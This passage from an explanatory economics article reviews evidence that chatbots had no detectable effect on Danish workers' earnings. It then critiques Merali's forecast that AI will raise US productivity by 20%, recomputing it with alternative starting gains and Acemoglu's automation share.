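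One study compared how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT's release for people who used chatbots and people who didn't. It also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't, to reduce bias from eager users differing from other workers in ways that affect pay. Neither comparison showed a detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation studied, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

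Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour in Denmark's standard 37-hour week. This is far below the 40% that Noy and Zhang found on writing tasks. Several reasons could explain the difference:

- Experiments measure only tasks that suit a chatbot, while a teacher or accountant spends most of the week on other work. If a chatbot saves 40% on tasks that fill 7.5% of the week, the total saving is 3%.
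- Experiments give people a finished brief, the tool and a reason to use it. At work, employees may use a chatbot rarely or without training, and the Danish researchers found larger benefits where employers encouraged its use.
- AI also created work. About 8% of workers reported new tasks, such as teachers checking whether students had used ChatGPT for their homework.

Another explanation is that most of the productivity gains didn't reach workers as higher earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3% to 7% did. Even at 7%, a 3% time saving would raise pay by about 0.2% (0.03 × 0.07), too little for the study to detect. A salaried employee is in a similar position to a freelancer paid by the hour, because the employer pays for the same hours and receives any extra work done in them.

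The finding is strong evidence for its time and place because it uses official pay records and a large sample. It is weaker evidence about 2026 because employers adjust salaries slowly and the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were much less capable than today's agents. The 3% figure also relies on people's own estimates, which METR's trial showed can be badly wrong.

### From task gains to national productivity

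Economists also use task experiments to forecast national growth. Merali projects that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years, adapting a method from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The method relies on Hulten's theorem, under which the national gain from more efficient work in one part of the economy is approximately that part's share of the economy multiplied by its own gain.

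Merali multiplies three numbers:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199

Multiplying the share of US tasks that AI can affect (19.9%) by the average productivity gain on those tasks (175.1%) and by labor's share of their costs (57%) gives 19.9%. The result matches the first figure by coincidence.

The 175.1% combines two findings from Merali's 2025 experiment. The first is an 81.3% gain in earnings per minute, which makes people with AI 1.813 times as productive as people without it. The second is an 8% yearly fall in task time, which Merali assumes will continue. After five years, the midpoint of the decade, tasks would take 0.92⁵ = 0.66 times as long, and 1.813 ÷ 0.66 gives about 2.75, a gain of 175%.

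#### Replacing the 81.3%

The starting figure is too high for estimating national productivity because it averages individual rates and measures the gain against a single occupation and task. National productivity is total output divided by total hours, so the change in average completion time is the better starting point.

People without AI averaged 1,600 seconds and people with it averaged 1,499, so the group with AI completed 6.7% more work per hour. Adjusting for occupation and task raises this to 9.8%. The table keeps Merali's other assumptions and changes only the starting gain.

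| Starting gain | Basis | Gain after five years | National gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81.3% | Reported earnings per minute | 175% | 19.9% |
| 50% | Average earnings per minute | 128% | 14.5% |
| 9.8% | Average time, adjusted | 67% | 7.6% |
| 6.7% | Average time, unadjusted | 62% | 7.0% |

Replacing this one number reduces the forecast from about 20% to between 7% and 8%. Most of the remaining gain comes from the assumed trend of 8% a year. Even if AI saved no time at the start, five years of that trend would produce a national gain of 5.9%. As explained earlier, the 8% partly reflects the effect of having any AI at all, and the estimates among AI users suggest a slower and very uncertain rate.

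#### Other assumptions

Merali's forecast depends on task times continuing to fall at the same rate. But it uses year five as the average for the decade, so its result is lower than the gain at year ten. By then, the national gain would be 36% using Merali's starting figure, or about 16% using the unadjusted fall in average time.

Merali's forecast assumes that everyone uses AI wherever it can help. Acemoglu's calculation includes a fourth number, the share of exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate within ten years, which he set at about 23%. Merali leaves it out because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wage. Including it would cut the forecast from 19.9% to 4.6%, and the corrected forecast from 7–8% to less than 2%. Acemoglu took the 23% from research on computer vision, so it may be too low for chatbots, but people are also unlikely to use AI for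 every suitable task.

The full 19.9% requires clients and employers to buy 2.75 times as much of the work without its value falling. Producing 2.75 times as much per hour means spending 64% less time on the same work, so if they want no more of it than before, the saving is 0.199 × 0.64 × 0.57 = 7.2% of total costs. With the unadjusted fall in average time, the saving would be about 4%.

Merali applies results from nine short tasks in three occupations to a fifth of the economy. This assumes that the experiment represents all exposed work, although the gains on agentic tasks were small and uncertain.

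Merali acknowledges that the calculation keeps the mix of tasks fixed and ignores changes in wages and employment. It also leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of scientific research, so Merali suggests that 19.9% may be a lower bound. The share of exposed tasks comes from a 2023 estimate and may be too low now that agents can do work that chatbots of that time could not.

Hulten's theorem is about total output, not who receives it. A national gain of 7% or 20% could reach workers as higher pay, clients as lower prices or firms as profit, and Merali's formula has no term that separates these outcomes.
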